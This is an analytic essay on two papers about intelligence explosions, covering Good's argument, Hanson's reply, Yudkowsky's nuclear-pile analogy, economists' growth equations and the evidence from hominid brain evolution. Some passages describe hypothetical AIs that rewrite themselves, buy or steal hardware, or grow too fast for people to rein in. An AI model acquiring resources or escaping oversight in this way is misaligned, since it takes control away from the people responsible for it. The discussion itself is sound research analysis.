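# "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" and "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics": the arguments and how they have held up

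## The two papers and what they claimed

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable AI systems until they far surpass human beings. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and two later texts tried to examine it properly. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published the first, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", in 2012 as a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer volume edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. It briefly reviews the reasons for thinking that human-level AI would probably lead to vastly superhuman AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) took up the narrower and harder question of how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

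Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

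Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises imply that each machine can design a better one, but they leave open how much better. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor manages only a 5% improvement, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, as Good requires, yet capability levels off about a fifth above where it began. Most of the 2013 report is about how large these improvements would be. Yudkowsky also thinks Good set the starting point needlessly high, since a machine that surpasses every human at everything would be enough to set off an explosion, but a much weaker one might be too.

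### Where the texts came from

All three authors worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Muehlhauser was its executive director and Salamon one of its researchers. Until then, much of the argument about intelligence explosions had taken place on blogs, where economists and computer scientists had little reason to look for it. Both papers tried to reach those readers. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote for newcomers and for people with expertise in only some of the relevant fields. Yudkowsky said he hoped to attract economists and "economically literate modelers".

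The chapter began as a January 2011 extended abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion*, by Salamon and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They listed four reasons why progress might speed up after the first human-level AI. Software can run as fast as the available hardware allows. Anyone can copy it. Programmers can edit and test it far more quickly than they could alter a brain. And an AI that is better at AI design than its makers can improve its own design ability. On their figures, humanity a few hundred thousand years ago took around a million years to add enough output to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. After the invention of agriculture it took two centuries, and the modern world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes. They concluded only that today's pace of innovation is no guarantee of tomorrow's. But they also considered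 how fast takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, would be, and called the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid one "comparatively small, although non-negligible". By the time the chapter was printed, Muehlhauser had replaced Bostrom as co-author and that judgement had been removed.

The volume's editors, Eden and colleagues, asked contributors to restate the singularity, the popular name for a whole family of such predictions, as a coherent and falsifiable conjecture, and sent them fifteen questions. One was about the necessary and sufficient conditions for an intelligence explosion. Another, about the singularity hypothesis, was "Can it be refuted or corroborated, and if so, how?" The book opens with a part by believers and ends with one by sceptics, and many chapters are followed by a critic's comment. The printed version of "Intelligence Explosion: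 Evidence and Import" differs slightly from the one later put on the web. In a passage that the web version omits, Muehlhauser and Salamon count two theoretical constructions among the "difficult AI breakthroughs" already made: AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an optimal learning agent, which no computer can run, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite would help.

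"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) grew out of a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In late 2008 they argued through a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom", as they called it. Hanson thought it could not. James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts, and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in person in 2011 without settling it. Yudkowsky announced the report, which has 93 pages and 40,000 words, as the "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to that debate. MIRI's April 2013 notice, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, described it as an account of one of the open problems in the institute's research programme.

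### The three claims of 2012

Muehlhauser and Salamon state what they are defending at the outset:

1. There is "a substantial chance" that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything that humans value, while a controlled one, if people can manage it, would be an enormous benefit.

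"Substantial" could mean a wide range of probabilities. The closest the authors come to a number is saying that 90% confidence in AI within the century would be misguided, and that 90% confidence against it seems wrong too. They say outright that the claim is not scientific, since nobody has yet made technological forecasting into a science.

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" defines AI as a system that matches or exceeds human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, doesn't qualify because it couldn't do original science, even with a month's notice. The paper allows for two broad routes to AI, whole brain emulation (running a detailed computer model of a scanned human brain) and inventing the software of intelligence from scratch. The basic argument for the second claim is that humans are probably far below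 the maximum possible intelligence, and are simply the first creatures with this kind of intelligence to evolve.

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" does not assume that machines will be conscious, that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) will continue, that hardware determines progress in software, that faster computers mean faster thought, or even that AI progress will speed up rather than slow down. It avoids a detailed story of the future, because a story with many steps is improbable even when each step is likely, and looks instead for outcomes that many different paths lead to, as with the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets. It defines an intelligence explosion as human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to something far beyond humanity, but doesn't specify how rapidly or take a position on whether the takeoff would happen inside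 one project or across many.

This makes the chapter hard to refute. Showing that Moore's law has ended, or that progress follows an S-curve, would not do it, because the chapter never claimed otherwise. The chapter is also hard to confirm, because a takeoff of three days or of several years might fit it.

### What counts as intelligence, and as an explosion

Both papers use Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. Optimization is the power to steer the future towards preferred outcomes, as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could steer a game into positions that it ranked as wins. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure, so human optimization works across domains. Natural selection also works across domains, but it is slow and wasteful compared with an engineer, so Yudkowsky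 includes the word "efficient". Muehlhauser and Salamon express the same idea as optimization power divided by the resources used.

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" defines intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used, so a machine that acquires more computers gains optimization power but no intelligence. The paper concedes this in a footnote. Taken literally, the definition means that an AI that conquered the world by buying a million servers would not have undergone an intelligence explosion. Yet the paper lists the chance to use more computers first among the advantages that might make AIs vastly more intelligent than people.

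Yudkowsky avoids this problem more easily because he doesn't rely on the definition. An early scientist who wonders why fire is hot should begin by pointing at the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks. Defining fire as the release of phlogiston would already assume a theory, and a wrong one. Similarly, Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" to mean whatever it is in brains that plays chess, invents guns and works out gravity from lights in the sky. Self-improvement then covers anything that leaves more of this ability in the system, including an AI earning money and renting servers with it. This seems the better approach for a question about consequences.

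Both papers also respond to mathematical arguments against an intelligence explosion. Matthew Mahoney defined self-improvement so that an isolated program must increase its Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that would produce it. One can then prove that this complexity grows only logarithmically with time. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky accepts the proof but denies that it matters, because nobody has shown that a machine needs this sort of growth to do impressive things in the real world. In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Muehlhauser and Salamon reply similarly to the computer scientist Drew McDermott. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that AI would lead to an explosion if people built it by an "extendible" method, one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott replied that no such method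 exists if P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast general solution. Muehlhauser and Salamon think the conjecture is probably true, but McDermott's formal version of the method requires each improved program to solve, in reasonable time, every problem up to a certain size in one of these hard classes. An explosion in their sense requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans, who can't solve all those problems either.

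The report also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, a distinction that later discussions often blur. In 1998 Hanson published a model of an economy in which computers running emulated brains can stand in for skilled workers, and he concluded that world output would double on a timescale of months. The growth in his model comes from having many more workers. None of them is smarter than the smartest human, and none invents anyone smarter. Good's thesis is about designers who produce better designers, so a jump in economic growth after the arrival of capable AI would not by itself show that Good was right.

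### Hanson's printed comment

In the two pages that follow the chapter, Hanson hardly mentions the explosion itself, which is surprising coming from him. He doesn't dispute the first two claims, and he calls the details about AI "mostly irrelevant" to what worries the authors. He writes that humanity's capacities have grown faster and faster over the long run, and that values have changed faster when capacities did. People who live as long as before therefore see more change in a lifetime, and they spend more of that lifetime alongside younger, stronger generations whose values they dislike. He takes a passage of the chapter about machines that surpass humans and replaces the machines with "descendants", and the passage still reads well.

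Hanson observes that Muehlhauser and Salamon want more than the modest success parents have always had in imprinting their values on their children. They want AI with a transparent design and a goal specified by its builders, and they want progress in capability to wait until somebody knows how to build it. He calls this "value totalitarianism", by analogy with political totalitarianism, which gives up economic growth to keep control. It would work only if transparent designs were an early and efficient form of AI, and only if every team agreed to use good values or the first successful team stopped all the others. Hanson doubts that this is feasible and dislikes the concentration of power it would require, but he concedes that it belongs among the options.

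The substitution of "descendants" is clever, but it works only if an AI's values would differ from ours in about the way our grandchildren's do. Yudkowsky denies this in the 2013 report, arguing that the space of possible minds is vast enough to include capable agents with almost any goal, even one that wants only more paperclips. No human generation has had heirs like that. Hanson offers no argument on this point in his comment, but his practical objection doesn't depend on the family analogy. The third claim is that a controlled explosion would bring great benefits if people can achieve one, and Hanson asks who would control it.

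### How far each text goes

"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" makes a stronger claim than "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" about speed, but its claims are weaker in two other respects. Muehlhauser and Salamon leave the pace open, while Yudkowsky defends the thesis that an AI could improve itself on a timescale that seems fast relative to human experience, too fast for any strategy that relies on people reacting to it and reining it in. The longest part of the report sets out his main arguments for this.

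However, Yudkowsky claims less about dates than the chapter does. He gives the timing of an intelligence explosion as an example of something that people would like to know and probably can't. His thesis is also limited to how fast a rational agent could improve if it were trying to improve as fast as possible and met no obstacles beyond those already in today's world. He sets aside regulators, cautious programmers and a collapsing economy for separate treatment. So a slow takeoff in a world that had deliberately held its AI back would not be evidence against the thesis. Yudkowsky presents even this limited thesis as an open problem. He describes cases in which reinvested intelligence fizzles out, grows steadily or explodes, depending on a multiplication factor k that he borrows from nuclear physics, and he asks each side to state its assumptions precisely enough for the historical record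 to rule some of them out.

That request is close to what the editors of the Springer volume wanted, and both texts can now be checked against more than a decade of new evidence. Events may have confirmed a claim, contradicted it, or not yet tested it because the condition it depends on has not been met. The chapter's second claim is conditional, and it cannot be proved wrong until somebody builds human-level AI as Muehlhauser and Salamon define it. Its underlying premises about hardware, algorithms and the returns to research can be tested sooner.

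## Returns on reinvested intelligence: what the idea says and how to write it down

Whether machines that design machines level off or improve at a runaway pace depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Yudkowsky calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much problem-solving ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself or its successors. He introduces the idea with an analogy to a heap of uranium.

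### The Chicago pile and the number k

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first man-made nuclear chain reaction. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, releasing more neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is 0.9, a hundred neutrons lead to 90, those lead to 81, and the total, including the original hundred, reaches 1,000 before the reaction dies out. If k is above 1, each generation is larger than the last. For the imaginary machines whose improvements shrank from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, k was 0.5 because each improvement was half the size of the one before.

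Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so his team used rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to hold back the reaction while they added the last layer. As Yudkowsky tells it, they then drew one rod out six inches at a time, and each time the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

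The value of k that afternoon was 1.0006. The doubling was as slow as it was because about 0.6% of the neutrons are "delayed": they come from fragments that decay some time after the atom has split. With only the "prompt" neutrons, which come out at once, k was 0.9946, so the reaction had to wait for the late ones to keep itself going. Had k been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that Fermi watched would have been over in a second and a half. That is a 1,200-fold difference in speed at the same value of k, and it comes entirely from how long one generation takes to produce the next. (In a nuclear weapon, k might be about 2.3.)

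Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy, and he points out one large difference himself. A rational agent looks for ways around whatever is holding it up, while a heap of bricks will not try to push the cadmium rod back out. He therefore thinks the problem looks more like economics than physics. But he keeps the distinction between prompt and delayed returns. An AI has prompt returns if it can use its gains immediately, by rewriting its own code or renting more servers, and delayed returns if it must wait for somebody to build a chip factory.

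### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

Yudkowsky then describes three cases, each with an argument and a story, and warns that they are points on a spectrum that reduces several independent variables to one.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Most interesting problems in computer science involve searching among exponentially many possibilities, so equal steps in performance need exponentially more computing power. An AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself therefore gets back only log(w). If it adds that gain to its original effort and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round returns 6.9078 and the second returns log(1,006.9078), or 6.9146. The third round's return is less than 0.00001 higher than the second's. In the accompanying story, people build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann,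 but the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of copies achieve only a little more than one copy does. Human workers stay cheaper. Chip makers stop building new factories because faster chips are little more useful, and life goes on mostly as before for centuries.

The sequence stops growing so soon partly because each round starts from the original 1,000 plus the latest gain and drops the earlier gains. An AI that kept them all would go from 1,000 to 1,006.9 to 1,013.8, and would have about 1,720 after a hundred rounds. This growth has no upper limit, but it is still not an explosion if the rounds take equally long, because the percentage gain shrinks every time.

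A more basic difficulty with "exponential effort, linear gain" is that it depends on the scale used to measure the gain. In chess, one of Yudkowsky's own examples, each time a program's computing power is multiplied by the same factor, its Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength, rises by roughly the same amount. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, on which a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of winning. Chess programs that improve linearly in Elo improve exponentially on that measure. General intelligence has no known natural scale, so it is hard to interpret the claim that its returns are logarithmic.

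In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson, but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. The world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades without collapsing or exploding. On this view, there is no obvious reason why moving from human brains to computers would change that. Any one AI is a tiny part of an economy of seven billion people, and outside research contributes far more to AI than any machine's work on itself. As AIs gradually take over more of the world's thinking, growth gradually speeds up. The disruption is unprecedented, but people have some chance to react.

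The "intelligence explosion" needs a prompt k much greater than 1. Yudkowsky argues for this partly from human evolution, which he thinks didn't need exponentially more effort for each gain in ability, and partly from a difference between AI and human progress. Agriculture, science and computers all produced gains that compounded, but nobody could use them to get a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent upgrades to itself. In his scenario, the first system with sustainable returns rewrites its software and buys or steals access to far more hardware. By the time those quick gains run out, it is intelligent enough to find slower and larger ones.

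The last two cases therefore differ in how soon the returns arrive as well as how big they are. If k stays fixed, even a large k gives only exponential growth, with the same percentage gain in every period. For that percentage to keep rising, something else has to change as the machines improve.

### Moore's law folded in on itself

The simplest example of such a change is a change in how fast the researchers think. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law continued unchanged past the point where a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect. In his view, chips improve because engineers work on them, not because eighteen months pass, so faster engineers should mean a faster Moore's law.

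Suppose that human researchers double computing speeds every 18 months, and that we move the researchers onto the computers. The first doubling still takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of their time takes nine months of ours. The doubling after that takes four and a half months. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, so speed becomes infinite after three years.

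Yudkowsky also gives a continuous version. Let y be the time that the researchers have experienced and t the time on the wall clock. If speed grows exponentially with experienced time, then

dy/dt = e^y

and the solution is y = −log(c − t), where c is a constant. The researchers' speed is 1/(c − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches c. For an 18-month doubling time this happens after about 26 months. The stepwise version takes ten months longer because its researchers have to wait for the end of each doubling before they get their faster computers.

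The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published much the same calculation in 1985, as Ord recounts, with the first doubling taking two years and progress reaching infinity after four. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that progress need not even be exponential to reach infinity in a finite time. The waiting times between generations of machines add up to a finite total if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

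Yudkowsky calls this the "fully-as-naive" extrapolation in the other direction from Kurzweil's, and does not offer it as a forecast. Chips run into physical limits, and researchers who think faster still have to wait for machine tools and experiments. He doubts that the real curve would look even roughly hyperbolic before it reached those limits. He concludes only that research should go substantially faster once researchers can use its results to speed themselves up. He also argues that rising difficulty is unlikely to cancel this effect. If difficulty rose smoothly and steeply enough to do that, he claims, human engineers should have made slower than exponential progress, which is false. The alternative is that chips become much harder to improve exactly when machines take over the work, which would be an odd coincidence. This argument has a gap, but seeing it requires a better equation.

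### Chalmers's thesis and Bostrom's ratio

Chalmers asked what premise Good had left out. *The Singularity* (2010) restated the argument as a sequence of machines, each creating a more intelligent one. To conclude that the sequence reaches superintelligence, Chalmers needed what he called the proportionality thesis. *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) states it as the claim that, among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If δ is 10% every time, fifty generations multiply intelligence by 117. Shrinking improvements, which undermine Good's argument, violate the thesis at the second step.

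The thesis supplies the premise, but someone still has to show that it is true. Chalmers thought that denying it might be the most promising way to resist the argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it. Thorstad (2022) challenges it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences of the singularity rest on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A sequence of machines that gains 10% each time on one measure gains a fixed amount each time on the logarithm of that measure. Nor does the thesis specify how long a generation takes, which in the Chicago pile made the difference between two minutes and a tenth of a second.

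Bostrom does include time in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he writes that the rate of growth in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that people, and eventually the system itself, put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does all the design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead halves whenever intelligence doubles, the growth rate rises with the square of intelligence and reaches infinity in finite time.

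The whole dispute is over whether recalcitrance would rise or fall. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives evidence for both. In many industries costs fall steadily as cumulative production grows, which looks like falling recalcitrance, though some of the fall comes from technical progress elsewhere in the economy. But people who try to optimize one particular system often get diminishing returns. Bostrom's ratio is a good way to organize such evidence, but it can't settle the dispute by itself, because unless someone measures recalcitrance independently, it is just whatever number makes the equation true.

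### The form that economists use

Economists already had an equation in which both halves of the ratio are things one can try to estimate. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain why ever more researchers were producing only steady growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) applies models of this family to the whole economy, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* shows that they generally give explosive growth once reinvested output can buy more labour, as it could if machines did the work. The version for AI research, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has it, apart from a change of letters, is

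(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the percentage growth rate of A, the level of software. R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much the growth rate rises with research effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. But people duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way, so with λ = 0.6 the growth rate rises by only about half. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort grows enough to make up for it.

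As long as people do the research, A has no direct effect on R. Now let machines do all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. If A stands for efficiency, doubling it halves the computation that each machine researcher needs, so the same chips can run twice as many. R becomes proportional to A, and putting this into the equation leaves

(1/A) · dA/dt ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If it is smaller, growth slows down. If they are equal, it stays exponential. Economists write the condition for acceleration as r = λ/β > 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead, which passes 1 at the same point.)

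If research effort grows at a steady rate, as it has for decades, software efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate too, r times as fast. At that rate, the growing effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty. The ratio r is therefore also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, so it can be estimated from history, before machines do any research.

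It also exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's argument about difficulty curves. If r = 0.8 and the number of human researchers grows by 10% a year, software improves exponentially, by about 8% a year. If machines then take over the work and their numbers grow only as fast as the software improves, progress slows down. This requires no coincidence, because the earlier steady progress depended on steadily hiring more people. Yudkowsky's conclusion may still hold for chips. He notes elsewhere in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" that Intel's spending on research and factories doubled more slowly than the power of its processors, which would put r above 1. But that spending includes money for equipment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that r is lower if labour is the only input that grows, and labour is the only input that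 software can multiply without more chips.

### Why "above 1" does not mean "fast"

Suppose the first doubling of A after full automation takes six months, and let λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r = 1.2. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, so every doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. The series 6 + 5.6 + 5.2 + … adds up to about 90 months, so in the model A becomes infinite in about seven and a half years. If the exponents are swapped, so that λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, r falls to 0.83, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and the series has no finite sum.

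| Time in months | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First ten doublings together (about a thousandfold) | 45 | 60 | 84 |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| All doublings, without end | 90 | no limit | no limit |

The famous difference between the two cases is in the bottom row, which matters least because nobody expects software to improve without limit. The thousandfold row is more interesting, because the supposedly explosive case takes just under four years to get that far and the supposedly fading one takes seven. In the explosive case, the growth rate takes nearly seven years to reach ten times its starting value. By then A has grown ten-billion-fold, and software could easily run out of room to improve before that.

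So an r above 1 does not by itself mean fast growth. The pace also depends on how long the first doubling takes and on the gap between λ and β. If the first doubling takes six days instead of six months, the whole infinite series ends in three months. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, r is still 1.2, but a series that starts with a six-month doubling ends after about 46 months. Later models separate these factors. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research group Forethought, has one parameter for the initial speed-up when machines take over, another for the returns after that, and a third for how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

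An economy of machine researchers with r below 1 keeps improving forever, though more and more slowly, whereas a nuclear pile with k below 1 dies out. The two thresholds differ because a fixed k above 1 gives steady exponential growth, which corresponds to r = 1. The equation doesn't allow progress to stop completely, which Ord considers an accident of its mathematical form. A more flexible equation can easily produce a curve that flattens out.

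Ord has a more serious complaint about the time it takes to go round the loop, which he calls the generation time, a term from population growth and nuclear chain reactions. The equation treats improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back at once, but in reality somebody has to design a new model, train it and put it to work. Ord proves that when gains arrive in separate steps, capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the steps shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. The size of each gain hardly matters, as long as the gains don't shrink too quickly. Even a system that squared its ability at every step would never reach infinite capability if each step took a month.

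In the worked example, A has to double in three months by the eleventh doubling, and according to Chan and colleagues, frontier training runs can take that long or longer. From then on, progress keeps to the schedule only if each training run more than doubles A or if the runs become shorter. The runs are not an absolute barrier, because developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from the start. But Ord thinks generation times will probably reach some minimum. In his sketch, growth speeds up while automation shortens the loop, settles into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally flattens as software nears its limits. This would be an explosion in the ordinary sense of the word, but it would not involve a mathematical infinity.

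### What the 2013 report asked for, and what it got

Yudkowsky wanted equations because he was tired of arguments by historical comparison. He lists about a dozen growth curves, from chess ratings to the number of scientific papers, only some of them exponential. Anyone can pick the one that suits their view and call it the natural precedent for AI. He preferred to look for the causes of the curves, citing the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical regularity may break down when the conditions that produced it change.

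Section 4 of the report turns this into a programme with three steps. The first is to write each position in the debate as growth curves relating investment to output, precise enough that its consequences can be calculated, and to state which past observations are supposed to rule out the alternatives. The second is to build a common model from which all the positions can be assembled, with a large table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The third and most ambitious is to put a probability distribution over all the regular curves that past observations have not ruled out. Yudkowsky distinguished this from fitting one best curve, which would claim more knowledge than anybody has. He hoped for "a handful of yeses and nos", but thought that early attempts would more probably return "Dunno".

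Later models supply a good part of the first step. Given λ, β and a first doubling time, anyone can calculate what follows, so people who disagree about an explosion can now say which number they disagree about. Work on the common model has also begun. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* builds on earlier estimates of returns, and related models add hardware research, growing investment in chips and partial automation.

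Historical data have falsified little. Most of the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use have ranges that run from below 1 to well above it. They add that researchers have tested these models against growth of a few per cent a year, so applying them to the far faster growth of an intelligence explosion is the kind of extrapolation that the Lucas critique warns about. Ord shows that once one allows equations other than a simple power of A, no finite stretch of data can show whether growth would run to infinity. The data could still show whether growth is speeding up, which is more useful to know.

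The model's largest omission is intelligence. When A measures efficiency, the equation describes more and more machine researchers of the same ability, which Ord says is really a "labour explosion". Yudkowsky had made the same objection to Hanson's model of an economy of emulated brains. A can stand for capability instead, but only if we assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to it, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. A huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case the model understates what smarter machines could do. The model also doesn't answer Thorstad's objection. He disputes the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through self-improvement, and no one has yet written down a return curve for that.

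## The argument from human evolution

The economists' equation has no term for a smarter researcher, and in 2013 no machine had made itself noticeably more intelligent. To see what returns on intelligence might look like, Yudkowsky turned to the one process that has certainly produced a general intelligence, the evolution of humans from apes. This is the main positive argument of "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", and it goes roughly like this:

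1. Natural selection is a weak optimizer. It has no foresight and depends on chance mutations. It also worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, with no new invention as basic as sex.
2. Hominids (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) nevertheless became much more intelligent, and later gains did not take ever longer than earlier ones. On Yudkowsky's figures, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an upright ape, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us.
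3. Brains grew about fourfold while their algorithms, the ways they process information, improved. Better algorithms must therefore have made extra brain tissue more valuable, or brains would not have grown.
4. So returns did not diminish on the way to humans. If a steady pressure from outside could keep improving minds, a mind that does the improving itself should accelerate.

The last step "folds in" the curve, as Yudkowsky did with Moore's law. He gives no equation for it, but a simple one shows what he needs. Let x be all the optimization that has gone into a mind, and suppose that its intelligence is x^a. Natural selection adds to x at a constant rate. Once the mind takes over, its own intelligence sets the rate:

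dx/dt = x^a

If a is 1, steady growth becomes exponential. If a is above 1, intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. If a is ½, so that doubling intelligence takes four times the total effort, the self-improving mind gains the same amount of intelligence every year. Yudkowsky thinks, based on the hominid record, that a is 1 or slightly more. Even then, a mind low on the curve would make little progress without outside help, and he thinks every AI was in this position when he wrote.

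### How fast a useful gene can spread

Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* are names for fossils and weren't chosen to mark equal steps in intelligence. He replies that the tools, campfires and brain sizes look as if they improved at a steady or slightly rising rate, though he admits this argument is loose. But if selection for better brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, the last 1.8 million years could contain as much selection on brains as all earlier animal evolution. Returns could then have fallen steeply without the dates showing it.

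To limit this possibility, he uses two standard formulas from population genetics. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage of s, so that they leave 1 + s times as many offspring as average. Its probability of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, because most new mutations die out by chance while few individuals carry them. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 768 generations if it does. The first row of the table is Yudkowsky's case, and the others apply the same formulas to smaller advantages.

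| Fitness advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 768 | 19,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,675 | 190,000 |
| 0.003% | 0.006% | 768,000 | 19 million |

If the fitness benefit of each beneficial mutation had fallen a thousandfold, a typical one would have needed longer to spread than the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and would almost certainly have died out first. Yudkowsky therefore argues that three things can't all be true: that humans are only slightly smarter than chimpanzees, that there was a great deal of selection between them, and that the fitness return on each mutation fell sharply. Such a fall would have stalled evolution, so if selection was intense, the gap in intelligence must be large.

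This rules out a collapse in returns, but they could still have declined considerably. Even if the advantage fell tenfold, nine mutations could spread one after another in the time since *Homo erectus*, and many more could spread at the same time. Selection can also change a trait that depends on thousands of genes by making each helpful variant slightly more common, without any of them spreading to the whole population.

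The formulas also measure offspring, but the argument needs a measure of intelligence. If everyone prefers the cleverest mates, a tiny edge in cleverness brings a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky concedes this for sexual selection and says it should lower our estimate of the returns a machine would get. The concession should extend to any contest where being slightly cleverer than the neighbours is an advantage. In such contests, each successive mutation can bring the same 3% advantage in offspring while adding less ability than the last. A machine trying to improve its own code doesn't benefit from outwitting its neighbours in this way.

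### What the skulls show

Newer fossil research supports the claim about pace but undermines the claim about constant pressure. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed the skull capacities of 285 fossil hominids. Because the age, body weight and even the species of many specimens are uncertain, they built 1,000 versions of the data, sampled 1,000 possible family trees, and ran each of their models 1,000 times. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within individual species, not in sudden jumps when new species appeared. This growth was also faster in later species, with a correlation of 0.74 between a species' rate of growth and how recently it lived. These results are much better evidence against a continual slowdown than the dates of three named fossils.

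But Püschel and colleagues also reject the idea of a constant pressure towards larger brains. They think selection varied in strength between species and periods, and that the acceleration fits a feedback between brain size and factors such as social life, culture, technology or language. In that case, we can't infer the returns from the pace of growth. If selection became three times as strong but brains grew only twice as fast, returns fell. Yudkowsky expected something like this, so he claims only that returns were roughly linear, even though brain growth looks faster than linear. The conclusion depends on how much the pressure rose, which nobody has measured.

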